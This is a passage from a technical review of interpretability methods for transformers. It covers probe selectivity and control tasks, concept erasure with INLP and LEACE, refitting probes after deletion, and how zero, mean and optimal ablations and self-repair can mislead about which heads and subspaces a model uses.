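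A probe's success is weak evidence that the head uses the information, because a head's vectors can carry nearly everything in the residual stream whether or not the head needs it. In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on mathematics problems, with a 512-dimensional state at each position and 64-dimensional heads. They computed each head's value vector from the final state of the encoder (the part that reads the problem), then trained an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to rebuild the state's 512 numbers from the head's 64. The mean squared error averaged about 0.009 across heads. Normalization gives the entries of the state a mean square of about 1, so if the error is an average over entries, the value vector had lost only about 1% of the state. For their own architecture,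 which gives each head an extra vector describing the relation between two tokens, the error was about 0.017.

An affine map from 64 numbers can only reach a 64-dimensional slice of the 512-dimensional space, so the states must already lie close to such a slice. This may be less true of a large model trained on varied text. Schlag and colleagues also fitted the map to only 100 samples and don't mention testing it on others. If each sample was a single state, the map had 65 free parameters for each of the 512 outputs and could have explained about 65% of the variance in pure noise. Overfitting may have inflated the result, but it can't produce a 99% fit by itself.

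The experiment used complete value vectors, but it suggests what to expect from a removed subspace. If 64 numbers can rebuild nearly the whole state, 61 of them can probably rebuild most of it. A probe would then find word identity, position and grammar there even if the head used none of them. A head's weights exclude most directions of the residual stream, but they exclude much less information when that information is repeated along many directions.

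### Did the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe with enough parameters can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters for probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

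| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe does 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but it is also much better at memorising, so the gain isn't evidence that ELMo encodes more than the linear probe found. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also improved selectivity on this task. Dropout, the most common safeguard at the time, did not consistently improve it.

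Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read in the first layer. Comparing a kept subspace with a removed one could mislead in the same way, because a linear probe on 125 dimensions can memorise far more than one on 3. Each probe therefore needs its own control task.

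*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. The random labels in a control task should preserve any shortcut that a probe might exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

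*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot encode random labels. Activations that preserve each word's identity contain the information needed to look up its random tag, so a high control score can reflect a rich representation as well as a powerful probe. The paper's own method, which extracts a property with a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

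Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the property, as with dimension 3 of the three-dimensional example.

### Erasing a property and running the model

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an algorithm for the removal, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

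```
start with P = I and an empty list of directions
repeat:
    train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the property from Px
    add w to the list
    let P be the projection onto everything orthogonal to the list
until no linear classifier beats guessing the commonest label
```

One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each partly predict the property. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a set of word vectors, to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They expected this, because the algorithm only prevents linear classifiers from predicting the property.

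Later that year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They erased one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final representation, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had. In the first version of the experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

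| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | BERT's accuracy after erasure | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
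| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not worsen BERT's performance. BERT apparently did not use it at this layer and on these inputs. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much erasure reduces performance, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish this.

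The result for phrase boundaries also depended on the inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, its accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions.

Grammatical relations show why the random control matters. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. Most of the drop would therefore have occurred whichever directions were removed, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this property. They also gave BERT the correct labels back after each erasure and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8%, so that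 erasure had removed other information too.

Another experiment erased coarse part-of-speech information from one layer and trained new probes on later layers. When the erasure was in any of the first seven layers and the word was visible, the new probes came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had recovered the information from traces that linear classifiers could not detect.

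### From hundreds of directions to a few

INLP often removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between two class averages, blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the other word vectors less.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why the averages matter. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Part of the proof is short. For any convex loss, a linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every vector with the average of its class. If the averages coincide, the replaced vectors are all identical, and the classifier has nothing to go on. (This concerns expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points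 out that a linear score can still be informative about how examples rank.)

A good probe often points in a different direction from the difference between the class averages, because it gives more weight to directions with less noise. Suppose two classes differ by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, with independent normal noise whose standard deviation is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. The best linear probe weights the coordinates 9 to 1 and is almost never wrong. If we project out the probe's direction, a new probe is still right about 93% of the time. If we instead project out (1, 1), the direction of the difference between the averages, no probe can beat chance.

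LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

```
r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)
```

Here μ is the average of x, and W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Q projects onto the directions in which the rescaled data covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with k classes, Q projects onto at most k − 1 directions, so a property with two values needs only one. The combined projection is usually oblique, as in Lesens and colleagues' method for compressing keys.

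*LEACE* repeats the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and left the property partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 and linear classifiers could no longer read it. The two methods also gave different results for where the property matters, with INLP doing the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP's damage at layer 6 may have little to do with parts of speech, since it had removed hundreds of dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) likewise describes mean projection and LEACE as more targeted than INLP.

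LEACE removes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer of a model. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part-of-speech information from the input to each layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older linear erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. LEACE may also do more than remove part-of-speech information, because losing that alone should not make a model worse than predicting from token frequencies. In Pythia-12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, while predicting from token frequencies alone gives 2.66.

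None of this guarantees protection against nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to choose what to remove. But *LEACE* reports that earlier nonlinear erasure methods worked poorly against kinds of classifier they were not fitted to. It conjectures that hiding a property from every possible classifier without destroying other information is impossible unless you know in detail how the data arose.

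*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading causal probing methods by how completely they change a property and how well they leave everything else unchanged, and finds a trade-off between the two in every method. Methods that switch a property to another value were more reliable than methods that remove it. The section on moving subspaces between prompts covers switching, which has its own problems.

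### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a trained probe's one direction from a model's activations usually leaves the property readable. A small drop in accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't establish that the model can do without the property, though many researchers draw that conclusion.

Jiang's example has two dimensions. Let a model store a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though y is still available. If they read the second copy, nothing changes, even if the model can't do the task without y. Neither outcome tests whether the model needs y. (As in the noise example, a better choice of direction would work. Deleting the component along (1, 1) removes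 both copies.)

The experiments used small models trained on three tasks that require keeping track of a sequence:

- parity, where the model must say after each digit whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s
- permutations, where it must track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values
- bracket depth, where it must say how many brackets are still open, from 0 to 10

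Jiang trained five kinds of model: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and Jiang trained each one four times per task, for 60 models in all. Jiang applied every probe and deletion to the residual stream after a whole layer, so none of the results test dimensions inside an attention head.

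After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 models. In the bracket task, deleting one direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe on its first layer still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by 0–4.9% according to the main text, which could suggest that the models hardly used the information the probes had found.

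Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 rounds, deleted the whole resulting subspace while the model ran, and compared this with deleting a matched random subspace. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

relative drop = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance)

| Model | Parity: relative drop | Parity: new probe's accuracy (chance 50%) | Permutations: relative drop | Permutations: new probe's accuracy (chance 17%) |
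|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% | 66% | 96.8% | 19% |
| Mamba | 46.4% | 51% | 97.4% | 22% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% | 52% | 98.1% | 18% |
| LSTM | 96.5% | 86% | 92.5% | 56% |
| GRU | 77.9% | 65% | 85.3% | 35% |

In nine of the ten combinations of task and model, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Erasing matched random subspaces never caused a drop of more than 0.04. The models therefore relied on directions in the erased subspace, even though deleting a single direction had suggested otherwise.

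These figures may overstate the contrast. An appendix reports single-direction drops on parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, well outside the main text's range, and does not explain the discrepancy.

Many of the erasures were also incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 rounds before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on parity even though a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, that drop shows that the LSTM used the deleted directions, but not that it needed the parity information, since much of it was still there.

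Another limitation is that, for parity and permutations, Jiang nearly always erased at the last layer. After that layer, normally only a normalization step and the output layer remain, and the output layer is much like a linear probe for the answer. If no linear probe can read the answer there, we would expect the model to fail, whatever its earlier layers were doing.

### A complete erasure that cost nothing

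One of the four Mamba models trained on parity kept its accuracy after INLP removed 23 directions, even though a new probe then scored only 51.4%, close to the chance level of 50%. This is the only run among the small models in which a complete linear erasure had no effect on accuracy.

Since the erasure happened at the last layer, the model could not have recovered parity from another position or a later attention layer. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the normalization made readable to the output layer. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, which can separate classes whose averages were equal. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a linear trace that the output layer could use. Jiang found that nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones on the intact activations, but this does not rule out nonlinear traces after an erasure.

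The bracket task is a better test of whether later layers use a subspace, because Jiang erased it from the first to third layers, which other layers follow. INLP reached its limit in every case, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 was itself destructive, with relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compared the results after removing 32 directions. The transformer's relative drop was 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones. The two Mamba versions had drops of 0.56 and 0.67, compared with 0.03 or less for random directions. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM, where the drop was 0.57 for the probe's directions and 0.28 for random ones.

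Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-dimensional residual streams, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On parity, erasing up to 256 directions removed 0.71 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 0.89 of Mamba's, while erasing random subspaces removed 0.02 or less. But the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and brackets. On brackets, Pythia lost 0.42 of its above-chance accuracy even when the 256 erased directions were random.

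Comparing against a matched random subspace can change how we interpret a small drop as well as a large one. In the fine-tuned Mamba, deleting the parity probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one at 22 of the 24 layers. At the last layer, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the near-zero drop there was uninformative. Jiang attributes this to rescaling the features before training the probe, which gives too much weight to coordinates that hardly vary.

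### The same test inside a head

None of these studies erased a property from the removed subspace of a single attention head. In a head with 128 dimensions, of which a researcher has kept 3, the test could go as follows:

1. Record the head's keys on prompts from the task and on general text, with a label for the property. Write them in the basis given by the SVD of the QK matrix, so that the result doesn't depend on how the model happens to scale its keys.
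2. Train a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on the 125 removed dimensions, each with a control task.
3. Fit LEACE to the 125 dimensions alone, which leaves the kept 3 unchanged. Then train new probes on the edited keys and test them on texts that played no part in fitting LEACE.
4. Run the model with the edited keys and everything else intact, and measure its performance on the task and its loss on general text.
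5. Repeat step 4 many times with random directions from the same 125, equal in number to the erased ones. Include some random directions along which the keys vary as much as they do along the erased ones.

For a property with two values, LEACE removes one direction. A random direction holds on average 1/125 of the squared length of the removed part, so deleting it should do almost no harm. If erasing the property does clearly more damage than deleting a random direction, the model was probably using something along the erased direction. INLP could remove so much of the head that the random control would do damage too.

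If a new probe still succeeds after step 3, a null result in step 4 means little. If the 3 kept dimensions also carry the property, the test covers only the copy in the other 125. Testing whether the head uses the property at all requires erasing it from all 128 dimensions.

Suppose the average keys of plural and singular nouns differ by Δ within the removed subspace. For a query q, this contributes q · Δ / √d to the difference between their average attention scores. If q · Δ is close to zero for every query the head produces, the head is not using Δ to determine where it attends, even if a probe can read it accurately.

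### When the probe finds nothing

An attention head can use information that a probe reads only at chance, because an attention score depends on two vectors, the query and the key. This is an exception to Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use such information. Suppose that in one removed dimension, keys and queries are each +1 or −1 at random. Their product is +1 when they match and −1 otherwise, so the head can detect matches perfectly. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict a match from the keys alone. Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads work roughly this way, by matching positions in the list. A probe for such a property needs both the query and the key.

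An average over different kinds of text can also hide a property. Suppose the key of a plural noun is +1 along some direction in English and −1 in French, and a singular noun has the opposite sign in each. With equal amounts of both languages, plural and singular nouns have the same average key, so LEACE fitted to the mixture would not remove this direction. A head whose queries differ between the two languages could still use it in both. Ravfogel and colleagues give a similar warning about gender, which may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. In some of their experiments, they therefore trained each of INLP's classifiers on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task.

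When we edit a head's values, the result passes to later layers, including MLPs. Because MLPs are nonlinear, a linear erasure may leave information they can still use.

### Other routes for the same information

Editing a head's key or value does not change the residual stream from which the head computed it. Other heads in the layer still read the unedited stream, which also carries the property past the layer, where later heads can read it from the same tokens or others. In Jiang's transformer, the four first-layer heads had nearly identical attention patterns on the bracket task. Jiang infers that no single head was necessary, even though the model relied on the directions to which they all contributed.

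A null result for one head therefore means only that the model did not need that copy of the property while the others were intact. Later components may also make up for the loss, as the section on misleading ablations explains. One can erase the property from every head in the layer, or from every layer, and compare the results. If erasing plurality from one head has no effect, but erasing it from every layer hurts performance, the model probably uses plurality and can get it without that head.

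The remaining possibility is that the head's copy is sufficient for the task even though it is not necessary. To test this, one could erase the property from the inputs to the layer's other heads and from the residual stream that bypasses them, while leaving this head's input unchanged. If the model still does the task, but fails when the head's copy is also erased, the removed subspace holds a copy the model can use.

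A drop in performance also needs checking, because the erased direction may carry a correlated property. English plurals often end in "s", so a direction that separates plural from singular nouns may encode the ending rather than grammatical number. Irregular plurals such as "mice" would help to tell the two apart.

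## When does an ablation give the wrong answer?

Researchers usually treat the change that follows an ablation as the contribution of whatever they removed, but it can overstate or understate that contribution. Removing a subspace that the model doesn't use can still hurt performance if the replacement value disrupts later layers. The effect of removing a subspace that the model does use can be hidden if later layers make up for the loss or another head supplies the same information. An ablation can also make a head's attention flatter or sharper without affecting the head's information about which token to attend to.

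### The replacement value has effects of its own

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. The first, deletion, removes information about the current input, and only this damage reflects what the component contributed. The second, spoofing, inserts wrong information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

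Two made-up components show how much spoofing can matter. The first is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the model outputs its value. The second is −1 or 1, and the model outputs only its size, which is always 1. The average squared change in the output is then:

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampled value | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6, model outputs the value | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
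| −1 or 1, model outputs the size | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, mean ablation removes the difference between 4 and 6, which adds 1 to the error. Zero ablation adds 26 because it also removes the constant 5 that later layers always received. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's mean and its deviation from the mean, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling adds 2 because half of the time it supplies the value for the other kind of input. In the second row, the model doesn't use the sign, but mean ablation makes it look as if it does, because it sets the component to 0, a value the component never normally takes.

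Mean ablation can also hide a contribution, because it leaves in place any signal that is the same on every test prompt. The corrupted prompts hid GPT-2's constant push toward "her" in the same way.

The last column of the table is optimal ablation, the method that Li and Janson propose. It fixes the component at the constant that does the least damage:

```
a* = the value of a that minimises  E_x [ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]
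```

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and running gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input has a lower expected loss than a*. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since a* also carries no information about the input, any damage beyond what a* causes must be spoofing.

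Optimal ablation was tested on whole heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Most components probably matter little for this task, so the ratios may mainly show that the older methods exaggerate small effects. They don't imply that nine tenths of a mover head's apparent importance is spurious.

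The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

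Like mean ablation, optimal ablation tests only information that varies among the prompts, because the best constant for a narrow set of prompts can encode whatever they have in common.

Inside a head, the choice of constant can affect the result for queries and values. It has no effect for keys if the replacement comes after any rotary encoding, as the first section showed for zeros and a shared mean.

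Later comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement value matters most when a researcher replaces most of the model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, while replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3, a difference within the variation between samples. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) identified the same component as most important with zeros, means and swapped activations.

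*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports one measurement in which zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. But when the study kept only the components it had identified and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros made the circuit look better than it was because they also deleted components that opposed the answer. Reducing a head from 128 dimensions to 3 is a smaller version of the same test, so a success that depends on zeros is weak evidence that the 3 dimensions suffice.

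Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that call for opposite answers, on which a component has the values a and a′ with midpoint m. Replacing a with v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. For the component that is 4 on one prompt and 6 on the other, the midpoint is 5, so zero ablation is a dose of 5 on the first prompt and −5 on the second. On both prompts, this puts the component five times as far from the midpoint as its natural value, and on the second prompt it also puts the component on the wrong side of the midpoint.

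### Flatter and sharper attention

Suppose a head scores two tokens 6 and 4, which gives the first 0.88 of the attention. Removing half of the query-key dimensions leaves scores of 3 and 2, and attention to the first token falls to 0.73. Doubling the reduced scores restores 0.88 exactly, so removing those dimensions lost no information about the ranking.

Shrinkage of this kind is what we should expect from an arbitrary cut. If P projects onto a random subspace of r dimensions out of d, then on average

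q · Pk = (r/d) (q · k)

Removing a random half of the dimensions therefore leaves half of each score on average, and keeping well-chosen directions preserves more. In the example, the removed half supplied half of the gap between the two scores, so the remaining half gives the same ranking with less confidence.

In the extreme case, all scores are equal and the head spreads its attention evenly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates heads by imposing this uniform pattern. An ablated head still outputs the average of the values, so the ablation removes its choice of tokens but not all of its output.

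To check for shrinkage, one can multiply the reduced scores by a single constant, fitted on separate prompts, and measure performance again. This corrects the scale of the scores but can't restore a lost distinction between tokens. Suppose a third token scores 1 before the cut, and the cut leaves scores of 3, 2 and 2.5. Doubling them restores the first two to 6 and 4 but raises the third to 5, so the third token gets 0.24 of the attention instead of 0.006. The removed dimensions held the information that kept the third token's score low. Any matched random subspace needs its own constant, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in scale.

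Removing dimensions can also sharpen attention, which can look like an improvement. For example, if the kept dimensions contribute 7 and 3 to the two tokens' scores and the removed ones contribute −1 and 1, the intact head's scores are again 6 and 4. The ablation raises attention to the first token from 0.88 to 0.98. Even if that token is the right one, this doesn't show that the removed dimensions were harmful, because doubling the intact head's scores to 12 and 8 also gives 0.98.

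Prompts on which the head gives the wrong token a higher score than the right one can distinguish these explanations. If the right token scores 4 and the wrong one 6, doubling the scores lowers attention to the right token from 0.12 to 0.02, whereas removing misleading information should raise it. A fair test therefore compares the reduced head with the intact head after multiplying the intact head's scores by whatever factor works best for it. The three-dimensional head from the first section passes this test, because ablation changed its scores from 4 and 5 to 4 and 2, and multiplying the original scores by a positive number could not have reversed their order.

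### Later components respond

Ablating a whole component can also mislead because other components may compensate for its loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small's circuit for the two names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that removing the three main mover heads shrank the gap between the two names' logits by only 5%. Other heads, which the study calls backup name-mover heads, wrote the right name more strongly. Heads that normally lower that name's logit lowered it less, and one even began to raise it.

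In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers also respond to the ablation.

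The total effect of ablating a layer was often much smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually be at least as large if later layers merely relied on the ablated one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

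Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the Pile, many heads showed some self-repair. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

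Part of the repair needs no later head or MLP. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, which makes everything that remains count for more. If S′ is the new factor, then with no other response

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in length offsets 38% of the head's direct effect. This scaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, apart from any bias, so by itself it can change the loss but not which token has the highest logit.

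Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

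One paper estimates that, across models, normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, after capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere it describes the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity, and it advises treating the figure as a rough indication. It recommends either holding the normalization factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

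### Backup or released opposition?

Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A backup head may have added 0.7 once the first head was ablated, in which case the ablation understates what the first head does in the intact model. Alternatively, a later component may subtract 0.7 whenever the head adds 1, and stop when the head is ablated. The head's net contribution is then 0.3, so the ablation measures it correctly and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. Measuring the later component's contribution before any ablation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 if the component is a backup head and −0.7 if it offsets the first head.

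Components often oppose each other in this way. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the leading token's logit, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is ablated. The copy suppression head described earlier behaves similarly. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for 10% of an ablated head's direct effect.

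Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that released opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and varied the dose in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then measured the contribution E of later neurons, coordinates of heads' values, and singular directions, and fitted a straight line:

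E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope contributes more to the right verdict as the original signal weakens. Lines fitted on three doses also predicted held-out doses, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On this account, the later direction already responds to the strength of the signal in the intact model, so nothing switches on after an ablation.

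The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because all the directions promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalization. The earlier 30% concerns whole heads, general text and a different measure, so the two figures don't conflict.

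*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes a smaller share of the repair to weakened suppression. When the study removed ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads it had identified lowered the answer's logit by 0.32 less than their normal 0.41. Other components increased their contributions by 0.51, more than half of the total repair of 0.97. A linear relationship could still describe these other components, because a component that already supports the answer can support it more as the signal weakens. The study also found repair after crude rounding of the weights to 4 bits, so the effect is not limited to zero ablation.

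Some opposition between layers is part of ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Strengthening a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, nearly in proportion, and removing that output could turn the opposition into support. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so this mechanism can't explain its backup heads.

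Comparing direct and total effects takes an extra step for dimensions inside a head. The removed value dimensions write W_O (I − P) r to the residual stream, and their direct effect is what that adds to each logit. Query and key dimensions don't write to the residual stream, so one must recompute the attention pattern without them and hold all later components fixed. Lieberum and colleagues did this for the Chinchilla heads before letting later layers respond. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later components compensate for the ablation. The model may still use dimensions with a small direct effect, since early heads affect the output mostly through later ones.

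### Information that other heads also hold

An ablation can miss a subspace the model uses if other heads carry the same information, even if no later component responds to the ablation. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well a linear map can rebuild one head's queries, keys or values from those of two to five other heads, usually in the same layer. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, five heads accounted for 76% of the variance on average. In an untrained copy of the model, one head accounted for less than 5% of the variance in another, so the overlap comes from training.

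The study then discarded half of the model's key heads and rebuilt them from the rest as the model ran. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics tests fell by about 2 points, from 36.77% to 34.80%. Rebuilding half of the values instead lowered it by 4.30 points, and rebuilding half of both lowered it by 6.73.

This result shows that much of what half of the key heads hold is also available elsewhere. It doesn't show that those heads do nothing, because the rebuilt keys were still in use. If removing some dimensions of one head has no effect, those dimensions may therefore be replaceable rather than unused. The result is less informative about directions in which a head's keys vary little, which are often the ones researchers remove. Five heads can predict 76% of the variance while missing those directions entirely.

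As Kadem and Zheng point out, when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the mover heads and their backups. Removing the three main mover heads reduced the gap between the names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reports, from experiments that removed heads in groups, that the backups looked relatively unimportant as long as the main heads were working.

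Gong and colleagues prove that testing components one at a time cannot solve this problem. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same ablation effect, namely none. Their method removes a known set of heads S and then measures how much every other head's ablation effect grows:

growth of head u = (effect of removing u when S is gone) − (effect of removing u when S is intact)

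The effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. Gong and colleagues scored the resulting ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model.

Removing more heads also disturbs the model more, so the growth could come from general damage. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that did similar damage at similar depths. After removing the 16 closest matches, they could no longer find the backups, and the score averaged 0.40.

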